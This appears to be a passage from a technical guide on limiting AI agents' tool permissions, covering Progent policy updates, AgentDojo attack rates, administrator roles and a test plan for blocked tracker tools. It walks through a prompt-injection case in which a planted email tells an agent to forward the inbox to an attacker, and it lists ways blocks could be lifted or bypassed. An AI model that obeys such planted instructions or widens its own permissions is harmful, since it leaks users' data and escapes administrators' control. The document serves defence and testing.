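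In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email. The first policy only lets the agent search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes allowing three more tools, and Progent asks for approval. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model limits messages to that recipient, and Progent applies the change without asking. Another email contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if this instruction leads the model to propose allowing `send_email`, the solver detects that the change would expand the agent's permissions, and the approver can refuse it.

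Without a defence, attacks on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office and banking tasks, succeeded 39.9% of the time. With Progent, the rate was 1.0%, even though every expansion was approved automatically. The first policy without updates reduced the rate to 2.5%. Most of the protection in these tests therefore came from the policies that the model wrote rather than from asking about expansions. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion.

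Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person would have had few to review. But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a mistaken approval still defeats the rule, and the evidence on permission prompts suggests such mistakes are common. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticised an earlier version of Progent because its updates relied on a language model to filter out malicious instructions. With the solver, that objection no longer applies to silent expansions.

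The company doesn't need a solver for its own settings, because it can calculate every combination of user, application and tool. Before a directory sync or a migration takes effect, a program can compare the new values with the old ones:

```
for each user, application and tool:
    if new value is stricter than or equal to old value:
        apply it
    else if it lifts a block, or comes from no reviewed role:
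        hold it for approval
    else:
        apply it and log it
```

The last case is a compromise that isn't part of Progent's rule. A new employee starts with no permissions, so every grant is an expansion, and asking administrators to approve each one would overwhelm them. A role that somebody has already reviewed can therefore grant ordinary permissions, but it can't lift a block. In the example with Ben, the program would detect that his new role would lift the block on `create_issue`, and it would keep the block until someone decided whether to remove it.

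Progent also supports fixed policies, ranked by priority, that no later update can weaken. The company could block `delete_issue` and `export_project` in the highest-priority policy. That policy should contain only blocks, because a call it explicitly allows skips the policies below it, including any that would have refused the call.

### Administrators who can lift their own limits

In Claude, a member who manages identity and access could turn on Owner access in their own role and then loosen the organisation's policy for `export_project`. Each step is an authorised change, so the persistence property formally holds even though the person who wanted the tool approved it themselves.

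A better rule would require a second person to lift a block, which is why the record above has two entries under `may_lift`. Anthropic's guides don't describe a second approval for role changes, but the company can have someone else review those changes. It can also limit the tracker account itself if different people administer the tracker.

LiteLLM avoids part of the problem. Its administrators normally see every server, but if someone sets a list of servers for an individual administrator, that list applies despite their role.

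Claude's "View effective role" screen helps an auditor find members who can widen their own access, because it shows administrative permissions. It shows only the current state, so the company should save the results regularly and compare them. The screen is available only for members who are set to "Custom" and have at least one custom role. If the option disappears from Ben's menu after a directory sync, his custom role no longer applies.

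### Tests for the issue tracker

The company can't ask its provider to rename a tool for a test, but it can build a small server that has the same six tool names and only records the calls it receives. A tester signs in as Ana and asks the support assistant to use a blocked tool, then sends the same call by name from a script. The call must fail, and the server's log must not contain it. If the log does contain it, the error may have come from the server rather than the company's block. The tester should also check that `search_issues` still works, because a system that refuses every call would pass every other test.

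| Event | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Relisting | Refreshes the tool list | `delete_issue` and `export_project` stay blocked |
| Rename | Changes `delete_issue` to `remove_issue` | The gateway refuses both names and alerts an administrator |
| Removal and return | Removes `export_project`, runs the usual clean-up scripts and restores it | The gateway refuses it for the original reason |
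| Reconnection | Restarts the client and opens a new session | The gateway refuses a blocked call even if it is the session's first |
| New role | Gives Ana a role that allows every tracker tool | `delete_issue` stays blocked; the support assistant still can't update issues |
| Directory sync | Moves Ben to a built-in role | The block on `create_issue` remains until someone approves lifting it |
| Product migration | Converts the settings, then reverses the conversion | Neither step lifts a block |
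| Policy outage | Makes the policy unreadable | The gateway refuses every call, including searches, once its stored copy is too old |
| Block during approval | Blocks `create_issue` while a call waits for Ana | The call fails even if she approves it |
| Revoked credential | Calls the test server with a token that the company has revoked | The server rejects the token |
| Self-escalation | Has an administrator try to lift a block on their own account | The block remains until a second person agrees |

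In Claude, tools that the organisation's policy blocks should pass the tests with a new role and a directory sync, but those blocked only in a role can fail both. A tester should wait 15 minutes after each role change before counting a failure. On phones, the settings screen may still show a blocked tool as active, although Claude rejects calls to it. Ana's two agents need separate tests if they run in different products, and the company should repeat the tests after updating either one.

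Similar settings can also differ in where they apply. According to Visual Studio Code's *Use tools with agents*, a tool selection carries over between windows and user profiles, but each remote machine has its own. A developer who switches a tool off on a laptop has to switch it off again for a remote machine.

### Stale blocks, support requests and emergencies

Records of disabled tools accumulate, and some blocks may become outdated. For example, the provider might bring back `export_project` in a version that leaves out customer complaints, and the old block would then keep a useful tool from Engineering. The company can set a review date for each block, but the block shouldn't expire automatically on that date, because the tool would then become available without anyone having checked it.

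Switching to stricter rules can also interrupt work. If a company stops keys from inheriting their team's server list, any key without its own list loses access, so LiteLLM warns companies to give each key a list first.

More refusals lead to more questions for the support desk, especially in Claude, where an administrator has to work out which level blocked a tool. The decision procedure above reduces this work by returning a reason with every refusal. If the user shouldn't see the full reason, it can go to the administrator's log.

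Strict rules can also lock out the people who need to fix them. Anthropic advises administrators to export the member list before moving members to custom roles in Claude, so that they can restore access if something goes wrong. It also provides recovery instructions for administrators who lose access after turning on group mappings.

For urgent work, the company could allow exceptions that name one person, one tool and an end time, with approval from a second person. Exceptions should expire automatically, unlike the block they override. The company will rarely need one for the tracker, because it has blocked only its agents, not its staff. If an issue must be deleted during an outage, Ana can sign in to the tracker and delete it by hand.
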